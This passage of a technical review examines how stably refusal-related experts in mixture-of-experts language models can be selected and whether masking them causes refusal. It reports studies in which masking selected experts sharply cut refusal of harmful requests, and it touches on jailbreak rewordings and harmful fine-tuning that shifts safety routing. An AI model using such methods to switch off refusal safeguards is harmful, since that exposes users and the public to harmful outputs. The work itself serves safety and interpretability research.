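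A high score on one measure does not imply a large effect. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked 90 sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, once by how interpretable their features were and once by how well those features steered the model's output. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. For these two rankings it was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.07.

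Two methods can select the same components and still be wrong about their effect. Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to rank attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) in Sarvam-30B by how strongly they worked against refusal. The methods agreed on four heads in the last layer. Editing the heads identified this way should have made the model refuse more, but it refused between 0% and 6% of harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 3% without any edit. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because most replies reached the length limit before the model had refused or complied.

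## Does the selection hold when the prompts change?

A list of experts is useful only if it still applies to prompts that weren't used to choose it. The new prompts may differ slightly, such as other requests from the same collection, or greatly, such as requests in another language or reworded to get past refusal. Researchers have tested how some of these changes affect the selection of experts for refusal, but have tested others only for related tasks, such as choosing which experts to remove from a model.

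### More prompts from the same pool

The mildest test repeats the selection on a second sample of similar text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) does this for individual neurons inside experts. In Qwen3, the top 6.25% of neurons on two text samples from the same domain overlapped by 66.13%. Some experts contain many more selected neurons than others, so a fair chance baseline keeps the number selected in each expert and picks the neurons at random. The expected overlap is then 37.70%, compared with about 6% for two completely random lists. With the 37.70% baseline, the chance-corrected index is about 0.46, so the selection repeats more than chance would predict but still changes considerably between samples.

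Research on pruning (removing experts to make a model smaller) has tested whether the selection of whole experts is stable. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), the experts selected in each layer overlapped by at least 91.7% when the amount of text or the length of the passages changed. *RAZOR* (2026) compared selections made from non-overlapping subsets of one pool of text. The selections generally agreed more when there was more data, and agreement also depended on the score used to rank the experts.

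A safety selection is probably less stable than this. Pruning keeps the experts that matter most for text in general, and their scores can be far apart, but a difference score subtracts two frequencies that are often nearly equal. If an expert handles 8% of tokens on harmful prompts and 7% on harmless ones, an error of half a percentage point in one frequency hardly affects its rank by frequency but changes its difference score by half.

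Rarely used experts also need much more text. *Pruning and Distilling* includes a guarantee for selections from a finite sample, and one of its conditions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8E^2/\delta)}{n}} \le \frac{f_{\min}}{2}$$

where $E$ is the number of experts in the layer, $n$ is the number of independent tokens, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure and $f_{\min}$ is the activation frequency of the least used expert. In a layer with 128 experts, of which the router picks eight per token, and with $\delta = 0.05$, this requires about 30,000 tokens if the router uses all experts equally. If the least used expert handles 1% of tokens, it requires about 1.2 million. A thousand prompts of 20 tokens each contain only 20,000, and those are not independent. Real selections may well settle down sooner, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the requirement quadruples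 each time the frequency of the rarest expert halves.

### Another collection, another kind of harm

In *Pruning and Distilling*, between 22% and 30% of the selected experts changed when the text came from a different domain. The change was much larger in the study mentioned earlier, where the busiest experts for encyclopedia text and for code overlapped by 16.4%, but the two studies used different models and scores. Two collections of harmful requests should resemble each other more than two text domains do. However, there seems to be no published comparison of the expert lists that two such collections produce, though making one would require little more than running the same selection twice.

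The closest evidence on whether a selection holds across harm categories comes from factual recall. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) looked for the expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 that contributed most consistently to recalling facts. The study divided the facts' relation types (a country and its capital would be one) into five groups. In each of five runs, it selected an expert using four groups and tested it on the fifth. It selected expert 69 every time.

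This shows that the choice did not depend on any one group, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Any two of the five runs shared three of their four groups, which makes agreement likely. The test also covered only the top expert in one layer, which is easier to reproduce than a list of ten or 200. A harder test for refusal experts would select them on requests about fraud alone, then on weapons alone, and compare the lists. If the lists had little in common, a list from a mixed collection would mostly reflect which categories the collection contained.

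### Six languages in Sarvam-30B

Researchers have published overlaps between lists of harm-related experts for only one of these steps, changing the language. Kompella and Mahajan took their prompts from TwinBreak, a collection that pairs each harmful request with a harmless twin. They used translations of the same pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

For each language, they listed the ten experts in each MoE layer whose use correlated most strongly with the harm label, then compared the lists between languages using Jaccard overlap. Each MoE layer has 128 routed experts, and the router picks six per token.

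The overlap rises through the first half of the model, peaks in layer 11 and falls to chance by the last layer. The table compares layer 11 with the last layer, and also shows how well a probe could identify which of the six languages the input was in from the model's internal state.

| | Layer 11 | Layer 18 (last) | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean overlap between top-ten lists | 0.43 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
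| Experts that English shares with each Indic language, out of ten | 5–7 | 0–2 | 0.8 on average |
| Accuracy of the language probe | 40% | 96% | 17% |

Two random lists would share between zero and two experts about 97% of the time, so in layer 18 the English list overlaps with the others no more than a random list would. The researchers found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from a different developer, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to Sarvam-30B.

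The probe identified the language 99.6% of the time in layer 1, much less often in layer 11, and almost always in layer 18, near the point where the model has to produce words in a particular language. The middle layers therefore seem to process meaning in a form that depends less on the language, which would explain why they agree across languages.

Even the peak of 0.43 may be higher than we should expect on new prompts, because the prompts in every language were translations of the same requests. If the harmful requests in a few pairs mention a subject that their twins don't, the translations will too, and an expert that responds to that subject can be selected in all six languages. One could check this by selecting experts on half of the pairs in English and on the other half in Hindi, so that no request is used in both selections.

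### Are the last layer's experts language-specific?

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that by the last layer each language relies on a nearly separate set of experts for harmful requests. They suggest this may be why refusal can fail in one language and work in another. But the overlaps between languages would look much the same if layer 18 had no consistent harm experts in any language.

The selection always returns ten experts per layer, however weak their correlations are. Suppose each language had 100 pairs, the number the researchers used for a related measurement. The correlation between harm and the use of an unrelated expert would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Among 128 such experts, the tenth-ranked would typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.13. If few experts in layer 18 have a real correlation well above that, the lists will be mostly noise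 and will therefore differ between languages.

A comparison within one language would help show whether the disagreement between the English and Hindi lists is due to language. We could split the English pairs into two halves, select ten experts using each half, and calculate the overlap. An overlap of around 0.4 in layer 18 would mean that the English list is repeatable and that the disagreement with Hindi is due to language, but if the overlap were around 0.04, we could not conclude anything about language from the disagreement. The paper does not report such an overlap.

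In a related check, the researchers looked within the harmful prompts for experts that respond to the category of harm. In layer 18, the last layer, these lists still had an overlap of 0.117 between languages, nearly three times the chance level and equivalent to about two shared experts out of ten. This suggests that some of the layer's routing is common to several languages and relates to the kind of harm a request involves, but it does not show that the harm lists themselves are repeatable.

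### What an English-only list would miss

Suppose a developer selects experts with English prompts and expects the list to apply to Hindi. In layer 11, about six of the ten experts would also be on a Hindi list. In layer 18, usually one or none would be. Whichever explanation for the low overlap is right, the developer has no reason to trust the English choices in that layer for Hindi. This matters because, in Kompella and Mahajan's attribution, the strongest push towards refusal came from the last layer.

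These models are also less safe in the languages that the list covers poorly. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of the harmful prompts in English and an average of 28% in the Indic languages. Someone who tested only in English could therefore find a high refusal rate and a convincing set of experts, but miss the weakness in the Indic languages.

The model's internal representation of harm carries over across languages much better than the list of experts does. For each language, the researchers calculated the direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In layer 11, the English direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indic ones, and the Indic directions had a similarity of 0.95 with each other (1 means the same direction). Yet three to five of the ten English experts in that layer were missing from each Indic list. The signal was stronger in English,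 where the direction was 37.4 units long, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages. With a weaker signal, more experts will be close to the cutoff, which may explain some of the disagreement even in layer 11.

One remedy is to select experts separately in each language and keep those that appear on most of the lists, as stability selection does with subsamples. This would probably leave a usable set in the middle layers but might leave almost nothing in the last layer. In that case, the developer would at least know not to use the English list for that layer in other languages.

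### System prompts and jailbreaks

Adding a system prompt changes the context of a request but not the request itself. Marbut and colleagues calculated difference scores under three system prompt settings and reported how concentrated the scores were. In OLMoE, the entropy of the top-1 scores rose from 1.66 without a system prompt to 2.40 with the longest one, so the difference spread over more experts. In GPT-OSS 20B, the entropy stayed between 1.42 and 1.55. Different sets of experts can have the same entropy, so these figures can't replace a measure of overlap between the lists of selected experts.

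Jailbreak rewordings are the most severe change, because they are meant to stop the model from refusing. *SAFEX* defines its control experts as those that drop off the list under jailbreaks, so it would find none if the list stayed the same. A more useful stability test for this kind of selection is whether a second set of jailbreaks removes the same experts.

### Subject experts can look like safety experts

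Harmful and harmless prompts usually also differ in subject. Harmful prompts are often about weapons, drugs or hacking, while harmless ones are more often about recipes, emails or homework. A score based on the difference between the two sets may therefore select experts that handle chemistry or computer security but have no role in refusal.

Suppose 30% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones involve chemistry. One expert handles 20% of the tokens in any chemistry prompt and 4% in any other, whether or not the request is harmful. Its activation frequency is 8.8% on the harmful set and 4.8% on the harmless set, a difference of 4 points. A second expert responds to harm itself, handling 7% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 5% in harmless ones, whatever the subject. Its difference is only 2 points, so it ranks below the chemistry expert.

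The chemistry expert, like an expert that responds to "How do I", would pass any stability test that draws prompts from this pool. But the expert's difference between harmful and harmless prompts would fall to zero in a collection where chemistry was equally common in both.

Experts of this kind seem to exist. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* ranked experts in ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters by how strongly they favoured the tokens that mattered most in mathematics questions. Increasing the router weight of only the top-ranked expert improved every model's performance on a sample of such questions, by 3% to 45%.

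The subject of a request also appears to influence routing more than refusal does. Besides the harmful requests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested coding and translation requests with and without a condition that made the model refuse. Adding the condition barely changed routing, with divergences of 0.035 for one task and 0.010 for the other. Switching between coding and translation changed routing much more, with or without the condition.

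Matched pairs address the problem by covering the same subjects in both sets. In the example, each harmful chemistry prompt would be paired with a harmless chemistry prompt, so the chemistry expert's frequency would be 8.8% on both sets, a difference of zero. The second expert would keep its 2-point difference and rank above the chemistry expert. The correction is probably large in practice too, because matching more than halved the routing divergence that Zhang and colleagues measured between harmful and harmless prompts.

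Some of the remaining difference may come from wording. Two requests can share a subject but differ in the words that make one harmful, such as a request to get into someone else's email account and a request to get back into one's own. An expert that responds to the phrase "someone else's" would score highly on this pair. Matching also cannot show whether an expert responds to harm in general or only within certain subjects. To find out, researchers would need to leave whole categories out of the selection, then test the selected experts on them.

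### Testing one question at a time

A stricter design keeps the question the same and compares cases where the model behaves differently. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) did this for factual knowledge in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. Language models often answer a factual question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, so the researchers compared routing in the languages where the model answered correctly with routing in those where it didn't.

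GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B were tested on questions available in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset.

1. Ask the question in every language and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Average each expert's router weight over all the tokens of the prompt and reply. Then subtract the expert's average weight for that language across all questions, so that an expert in Hindi grammar doesn't stand out just because the model answered correctly in Hindi.
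3. Leave out the first and last few layers, and about 5% of all experts because they carry a lot of weight on many different questions.
4. For each remaining expert, test whether its weights tend to be higher in the languages with right answers (a one-sided Mann–Whitney test).
5. Keep the experts that pass at the 5% level and whose median weight differs by more than a set amount, up to 25 per question.

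The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the weights. Suppose the model answers correctly in three languages and wrongly in three others, and an expert has its three highest weights in the correct ones. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three languages out of six, so this would happen by chance 1 time in 20, which just meets the 5% level. This assumes the languages are independent, which is probably too optimistic, because closely related languages may use similar experts and fail on the same questions.

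The test alone would also produce many false selections. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers tested up to 4,608 experts per question, and about 230 would pass by chance. They therefore added the minimum difference and the limit of 25. Among questions with at least one selected expert, they selected an average of 20.4 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 16.7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

To check the selections, they deactivated all the experts found for a question and asked that question again in every language. They repeated this with the experts found for a different question and with the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

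| Experts deactivated | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Another question's experts are the more convincing control, because they passed the same filters and the router probably uses them about as heavily as the selected experts. The gap of at least 28 points shows that the method finds experts that matter for particular facts. But the researchers selected and tested the experts on the same languages. Selecting on 20 languages and testing on 11 others would show whether the experts also matter for versions of the question that weren't used to select them.

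The design depends on prompts that differ enough to change the outcome. For one of the datasets, Bandarkar and colleagues replaced the 31 translations with 11 English versions of each question, ten of them paraphrases. Deactivating the experts found with these versions made 34.5% of correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 50.1% for the experts found with translations. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 18.2% and 34.5%. Paraphrases produced less variation in answers and routing, and using only 11 versions reduced the test's statistical power.

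The same comparison could work for refusal. Models refuse many harmful requests in English but answer them in another language, so the two groups would cover the same subjects and differ in whether the model refused. The comparison would have to subtract each language's average, or experts that specialize in English would look like refusal experts.

Researchers would also have to interpret the control with another question's experts differently for refusal than for facts. A small effect is reassuring for facts because it shows that the experts are specific to one question. In refusal experiments, researchers would hope for a large effect, since an expert that affects refusal in general should matter for other requests too. If only a request's own experts mattered, no single list could cover harmful requests as a whole.

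Requests that the model refuses in every language could not be studied this way, because they provide no contrast between refusal and compliance. They may also differ from requests that it refuses in only some languages. Bandarkar and colleagues found that deactivating experts had markedly less effect on questions that the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, possibly because the model can retrieve well-learned facts in several ways. If the same is true of firmly established refusals, we would learn little about them from experts found using the inconsistently refused requests.

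## Does the selection hold when the seed changes?

A program generates its random choices from a starting number called the seed, so rerunning it with a new seed shows how much a result depends on chance. For expert selection, "changing the seed" can mean several things, and each affects which experts are selected in a different way.

The split seed determines which prompts researchers use for selection and which they keep for testing. A new split changes every score slightly. The subsampling methods described earlier measure this effect within one pool of prompts.

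Models often draw each next token at random from their predicted probabilities, so changing the sampling seed can turn a refusal into an answer to the same request. This matters only if the score counts generated tokens, as it seems to in *SAFEX*. Suppose a model refuses each of 200 jailbreak prompts with a probability of 45%, and all replies are equally long. The share of refusals then varies between runs by about 3.5 points (one standard deviation). In the earlier reply-length example, the expert handles 20% of the tokens in refusals and 5% in other replies, so its frequency would vary by about 0.5 points, which is enough to reorder experts near a cutoff.

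Researchers can avoid the sampling seed by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), as *SafeStart* (2026) does in its safety tests of MoE models. This makes a run easier to repeat, but it still uses only one of the many replies the model could have given. Drawing several replies per prompt and repeating the selection on each set would show whether the selected experts depend on which replies are used.

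Results can change even if every seed is fixed, because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the computer processes together. *SafeStart* lists its number format, batching limits and the exact revision of each model, details needed to reproduce a run closely.

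A rounding difference can swap two experts with nearly equal router scores. Even under greedy decoding, it can also change one generated token, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

The training seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing it produces a different model, whose experts do not naturally correspond to those of the first.

| What changes | Effect on scores from prompt tokens | Effect on scores from generated tokens | Are expert indices comparable? |
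| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split seed | Different prompts | Different prompts and replies | Yes |
| Sampling seed | None | Different replies | Yes |
| Numerical variation | Usually small | Small, unless a changed token alters the reply | Yes |
| Training seed | Different model | Different model | Only after matching |

### One expert, five splits

The clearest evidence that a selection can survive new splits comes from factual recall, not refusal. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, the source of the earlier test with five groups of relation types, selected experts by their effect on the model's answer.

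1. Give Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base an unfinished statement, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Record how far the model's score for the right answer, "Virginia", exceeds its score for a wrong one, "Milan".
2. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here the name of the road. This reduces the lead of the right answer.
3. Run the noised statement again, but replace one MoE layer's output at the last token with its output from the clean run. The resulting increase in the lead is the layer's "rescue".
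4. Repeat this for each layer on 128 facts and select the layer with the highest average rescue. This was layer 44.
5. Within that layer, restore one expert's contribution at a time. Consider only experts that were active for at least 64 of the 128 facts, and select the one with the highest average rescue. This was expert 69.
6. Test the selected layer and expert on 128 other facts.

The requirement in step 5 excludes experts that helped a lot but on only one or two facts. The table gives the results on the 128 held-out facts. The third figure is calculated from the reported difference between expert 69 and other active experts in the layer.

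| What the researchers restored | Average rescue |
| --- | --- |
| Whole output of layer 44 | 0.90 |
| Expert 69 only | 0.46 |
| Another active expert in layer 44 | 0.06 |
| Expert 69's contribution from a different fact | −0.03 |

Expert 69 contributes something specific to this fact. Router weight alone doesn't explain its advantage, because it beat the active expert with the closest weight by 0.46. When the researchers scaled both contributions to the same size, the advantage fell to 0.19 but remained clearly positive.

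They divided the 256 facts again with five seeds and tried five activity thresholds on each split, from 32 to 96 of 128 facts. All 25 combinations selected expert 69. On the facts held out in each split, its average rescue was 0.40, and its average advantage over other active experts was 0.34.

These 25 results amount to only five tests. Expert 69 was active often enough to pass even the strictest threshold, and raising the threshold can only remove competitors, so if it ranks first at the loosest threshold, it must also rank first at the stricter ones. It also had fairly few competitors. The router picks eight experts per token, so at most 32 of the layer's 128 experts can be active for 32 or more of the 128 facts. Any two of the random halves also share about half of their facts.

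Even so, five wins out of five are good evidence that this choice didn't depend on a lucky split. The earlier test, which held out whole relation types, is stronger evidence. Expert 69's rescue on the held-out facts was 0.44 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55), and its advantage was 0.39. But the researchers kept layer 44 fixed in this test, and they had chosen it using half of the same 256 facts. Choosing the layer again within each fold would test the whole procedure.

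### A stable choice can still be a small part of the mechanism

Expert 69 accounts for 51.4% of the layer's average rescue, so about half of the layer's effect comes from elsewhere in the layer. Restoring the whole layer instead of the expert alone added another 0.46 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.62, with each relation type weighted equally).

The noise reduced the right answer's lead by 5.7 on average. Restoring the whole layer recovered about 16% of that loss. Restoring expert 69 recovered about 8% and never made the right answer the model's most probable next token. Expert 69 had the highest rescue among the experts active for each fact in fewer than half the cases (53 of 115).

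Its effect also varied by relation type. The average rescue was 1.39 for five facts about where someone worked but 0.02 for seven facts about genre. These groups are small, but they illustrate why a repeatable selection doesn't guarantee a similar effect on every kind of prompt. An expert selected for refusal could likewise have a large effect on whether the model refuses requests about fraud but little effect on whether it refuses requests about weapons.

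The same procedure gave a very different result in Mixtral, where it selected expert 6 of layer 19. On held-out facts, this expert's rescue was 0.18 lower than that of other active experts. When the researchers repeated the selection with looser filters and 512 facts, they got the same layer and expert, which again did worse than the other active experts. The selection was therefore repeatable in this comparison too, even though the expert had no special role. However, restoring both experts that the router had chosen for each fact gave a rescue 0.30 higher than restoring other pairs from the layer.

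The researchers drew the noise only once for each fact, so they don't know how much the rescue would change with a new draw. They did test four noise strengths, and expert 69's average rescue was positive at all of them.

These results provide little evidence about how stable a list of refusal experts would be. The study selected only the top expert, based on its causal effect, whereas most refusal studies select longer lists based on routing.

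### Routing under small input noise

Numerical variation could affect the selection if tiny changes in a token's vector often alter the router's choice. In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) added random noise to the inputs of MoE layers in IBM's Granite-3.1 3B Instruct and compared the experts chosen for each token before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.65, so about a fifth of the chosen experts changed.

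This figure overstates the router's overall instability because it averages only the layers that an earlier test found most sensitive. These included the first two layers and, most sensitive of all, the last four. If other models have the same pattern, expert lists for their last layers would need particular care, since Kompella and Mahajan found the strongest push towards refusal in Sarvam-30B's last layer.

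The noise was also larger than its standard deviation suggests. Li set the standard deviation to a small fraction of the average length of a token's vector, such as 1%, but added that much noise to every number in the vector. At 1%, the total noise in a vector of 1,500 numbers would be about 39% as long as the average vector. By comparison, rounding to bfloat16 changes each number by at most 0.4%. Rounding errors can build up over many layers, but the experiment still tests a much larger disturbance than a single rounding step.

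The overlap between lists of selected experts can also differ from the per-token overlap of 0.65. If an expert loses a fifth of its tokens but gains as many others, its activation frequency stays the same. Random changes of this kind largely average out over thousands of tokens. They would matter more if some experts consistently gained tokens and others lost them, or if many experts had scores close to the cutoff.

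A researcher could easily measure numerical variation by processing the same prompts twice with different batch sizes, logging the routing, and comparing both the experts chosen for each token and the final lists. Doing this first for prompt tokens and then for generated replies would show how much of the difference comes from changes in the text.

### Run-to-run variation in pruning

Selection methods that involve training introduce more randomness. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small add-on to a model's router. They ranked the experts in each layer by how much their router weights had changed, discarded the add-on, and removed from the original model the experts whose weights had changed least.

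The researchers ran three configurations twice each on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, removing one to four of the eight experts in every layer. This gave 12 pairs of pruned models, which they compared on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy differed by 0.76 points on average within a pair and by at most 2.24. They therefore treat differences below 2.2 points as too small to interpret on their own.

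The largest difference between repeated runs came with three experts removed per layer, where one configuration scored 32.35% in the first run and 30.11% in the second. Another configuration, run only once, scored 31.37%, so which of the two configurations looked better depended on the run. Four other runs, which differed in add-on size, training length and other settings, varied by 1.9 to 3.0 points, about as much as the largest difference between repeated runs.

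The cause of the variation is unclear. The published recipe specifies a single random seed, so if both runs used it, the differences must come from numerical variation or from settings that differed slightly.

The variation is small compared with the benefit of the method. With half of the experts removed, the main configuration kept 27.5% accuracy, compared with 16.3% for random removal and 44.8% for the full model. But, as in ordinary feature selection, similar accuracy doesn't show that two runs selected the same experts. Janati and colleagues do not report the overlap between the paired selections, but anyone could calculate it from their released pruned models if the release includes both runs. Two random selections of four experts out of eight would overlap by 0.36 on average, so the measured overlap would have to be well above that to show a stable choice.

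### Why indices mean nothing across separately trained models

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained a small MoE model with five seeds and found that its average error in predicting text hardly varied. On web text, for example, the error was 5.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The five models may still have divided the work among their experts differently.

Even if they had, the expert that does a given job would probably have a different index in each model. The numbering of experts is arbitrary, as *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) explains. If we swap experts 1 and 2 in the toy layer from the first section and also swap their columns in the router matrix, every token still goes through the same weights and the output is identical.

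Comparing expert indices directly can make two models look unrelated even when their experts divide the work in the same way. Suppose each model has ten refusal experts among the 128 in a layer, with the same functions but randomly assigned indices. On average, the two lists of indices would overlap only at the chance level of about 0.04.

To compare the models, researchers first have to match their experts. One approach is to run the same text through both models and count how many tokens each pair of experts has in common. The table below shows invented counts for 300 tokens, with three experts in each model and one expert per token.

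| | Model 2, expert 1 | Model 2, expert 2 | Model 2, expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, expert 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model 1, expert 2 | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Model 1, expert 3 | 2 | 43 | 55 |

Of the six possible pairings, the one with the highest total pairs model 1's experts 1, 2 and 3 with model 2's experts 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 45 + 48 + 55 = 148 tokens. Starting with the largest number and then taking the largest remaining number each time gives a total of only 117, because it pairs expert 3 with expert 3 (55 tokens) and expert 1 with expert 1 (50), which leaves expert 2 with expert 2 (12).

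The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible pairing, which would be impossible with 128 experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies it to counts of this kind to align experts between neighbouring layers of one model. *On Linear Mode Connectivity* applies it to separately trained models, but compares the experts' weights instead of their tokens. The paper then aligns the neurons inside each matched pair, because their order is arbitrary too.

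Once the experts are matched, we can compare the two models' lists. Suppose the safety selection picks experts 1 and 3 in the first model and experts 2 and 3 in the second. By index, the lists share one of three experts, an overlap of 0.33, but after matching they are identical.

Matching can also create agreement by chance, because the algorithm picks the pairing that makes the two models as similar as possible. If the experts are matched on harmful prompts, the matching will tend to align the experts that respond to those prompts. A fairer method would match the experts on ordinary text, then compare their safety scores on separate prompts. Shuffling the harm labels, as before, would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

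Matching within each layer, which compares layer 20 only with layer 20, would also miss cases where two models handle refusal in different layers.

### Similar specialists in a vision model

The closest evidence on training seeds comes from image models. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an MoE model to imitate three vision models, CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. The model has four MoE layers, each of which sends every piece of an image to three of its 15 routed experts. The researchers trained the model with several seeds, recorded how often it used each expert when imitating each vision model, and used the Hungarian algorithm to match the experts from each seed to those from the first.

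After matching, similar patterns appeared for every seed. In the early and middle layers, different teachers mostly used different groups of experts, while the deepest layer was more mixed. The researchers conclude that their training method reliably produces this specialisation.

They show this agreement only in a figure and report no overlap score or chance level. These omissions matter because they describe each expert by its use for just three teachers, and with 15 experts to choose from, many experts would have a close match in the other model even if the two models were unrelated.

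The training method also makes this kind of specialisation more likely than in a language model. The router receives the teacher's identity as an input, so it can easily assign different experts to different teachers, whereas a language model's router gets no label marking a request as harmful. The experiment makes it plausible that experts can develop similar roles under different seeds, but refusal might still depend on different experts from one seed to the next.

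### Refusal experts in modified copies

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) normally keeps the experts in the same order, so researchers can compare experts in a model and its fine-tuned version by index. According to *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), fine-tuning can shift routing on harmful prompts away from the safety-critical experts. But this shift doesn't necessarily change the list of safety-critical experts. If an expert's activation frequency falls by 2 percentage points on both harmful and harmless prompts, its difference score stays the same.

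For individual neurons, *GateBreaker* (2025) found that those linked to safety in one model also mattered in fine-tuned relatives, though to a varying degree.

Quantised copies, which store a model's weights with fewer bits, also keep the original order, though the coarser rounding can swap experts with nearly tied scores. Selecting experts in both the original and the copy with the same prompts would show how often this changes the list.

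A short search found no published study that measures how much the lists of selected refusal experts agree across split seeds, across training seeds, or between a model and its fine-tuned or quantised copy. The single comparison in *SAFEX* doesn't fill this gap.

New split seeds would be the easiest to test, because researchers can reuse logged routing. Training several large models from scratch would be very expensive, but researchers could start from one pretrained model and repeat only the later training that teaches it to refuse, using a new seed each time. The copies would all have the same expert numbering, so their lists could be compared without first matching experts. If refusal depended on different experts in each copy, a list made for one copy would be unreliable for the others. If the lists agreed, the pretrained model probably determines which experts refusal will use, though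 a model pretrained with another seed could still use different ones.

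## Do the selected experts cause refusal?

A method can select the same experts whatever the prompts and seed, even if refusal doesn't depend on any of them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the selected experts and measure the effect on refusal. Choosing what to compare the result with is difficult because masking experts can change much more than refusal. A damaged model may stop refusing simply because its output no longer makes sense.

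### What a causal test needs

The usual control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen experts, but this control can be too weak in a model with many experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert linked to words about time lowered the probability of such words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert changed it by 0.0%. That model has more than a thousand experts in some layers, so the router was probably not using the random expert on those prompts.

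Each random set should have as many experts in each layer as the selected set, and its experts should handle about the same share of tokens. Researchers also need many such sets. With ten random sets, disabling the selected experts would lower refusal the most by chance 1 time in 11. With 99 sets, this would happen 1 time in 100. The test should also use requests that weren't used to select the experts.

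Even a well-matched random control does not rule out general damage to the model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that produce a few extreme values that the rest of the model relies on. Removing these three of 6,144 experts cut accuracy on school mathematics from 89.6% to 42.4% and made the model write repetitive, uninformative text. Removing three random experts had almost no effect.

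If a list of refusal experts happened to include one of these three, masking the list could easily lower refusal more than masking a matched random set, even though the three have no special connection with refusal. They already play this role in the base model, before any chat training. Researchers therefore also need to test the masked model on ordinary tasks and count nonsensical replies.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) gives an example of a convincing result. It moved hazardous biological knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. In one model, removing them lowered the score on a test of that knowledge by 15.1 percentage points, but lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam questions, by only 1.0. In one of five random draws, removing the same number of other experts from each layer raised the hazardous-knowledge score by 0.7 points and lowered the MMLU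 score by 0.7. The experiment tested knowledge, not refusal, and the researchers had built the experts for removal, but a study of refusal could report the same four measurements.

Masking also changes the vectors that later layers receive, so the routers there may pick different experts. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) reports that accounting for this can change which combinations of experts look important.

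### Masking experts in five models

Siddiky and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements. They selected experts on one set of prompts, masked them, and hand-labelled the replies to 100 new harmful requests. They compared the experts that had the highest router-gradient scores with three kinds of alternatives: sets of the same size, sets handling about the same share of tokens, and sets with the same number of experts in every layer.

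The table gives the results for the largest sets. The refusal counts are calculated from the relative changes that the researchers report.

| Model | Experts masked | Refusals before, of 100 | After masking by gradient score | After masking by difference score, same layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 11 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 | 94 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 35 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
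| OLMoE-1B-7B | 21 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 94 | 74 | 93 |

In every model except Mixtral, masking the experts with high gradient scores lowered refusal by more than the choice of test requests could explain. Mixtral's best result came from masking only five experts, which reduced refusals from 58 to 49 out of 100 requests. Chance could produce a difference of that size.

Masking the experts with the highest difference scores had little effect in most models, but it increased refusals in OLMoE, as did masking random experts. The fall from 34 to 9 is therefore even larger relative to random masking than relative to the unmodified model.

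The gradient-selected experts lowered refusal more than the average of ten random sets in all 25 combinations of model and set size. However, the researchers report only that average, so a single random set may sometimes have come close. The gradient-selected experts were also mostly in later layers, and the researchers didn't require the random sets to have the same number of experts in each layer. Their layer-matched control used experts with high difference scores, so they didn't compare the gradient-selected experts with random experts from the same layers.

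None of the masked models produced unusable replies in these tests. The researchers also gave each model 100 harmless requests while masking the gradient-selected experts, and none refused or replied incoherently. This makes general damage to the models a less likely explanation, but the researchers didn't measure whether the replies were accurate.

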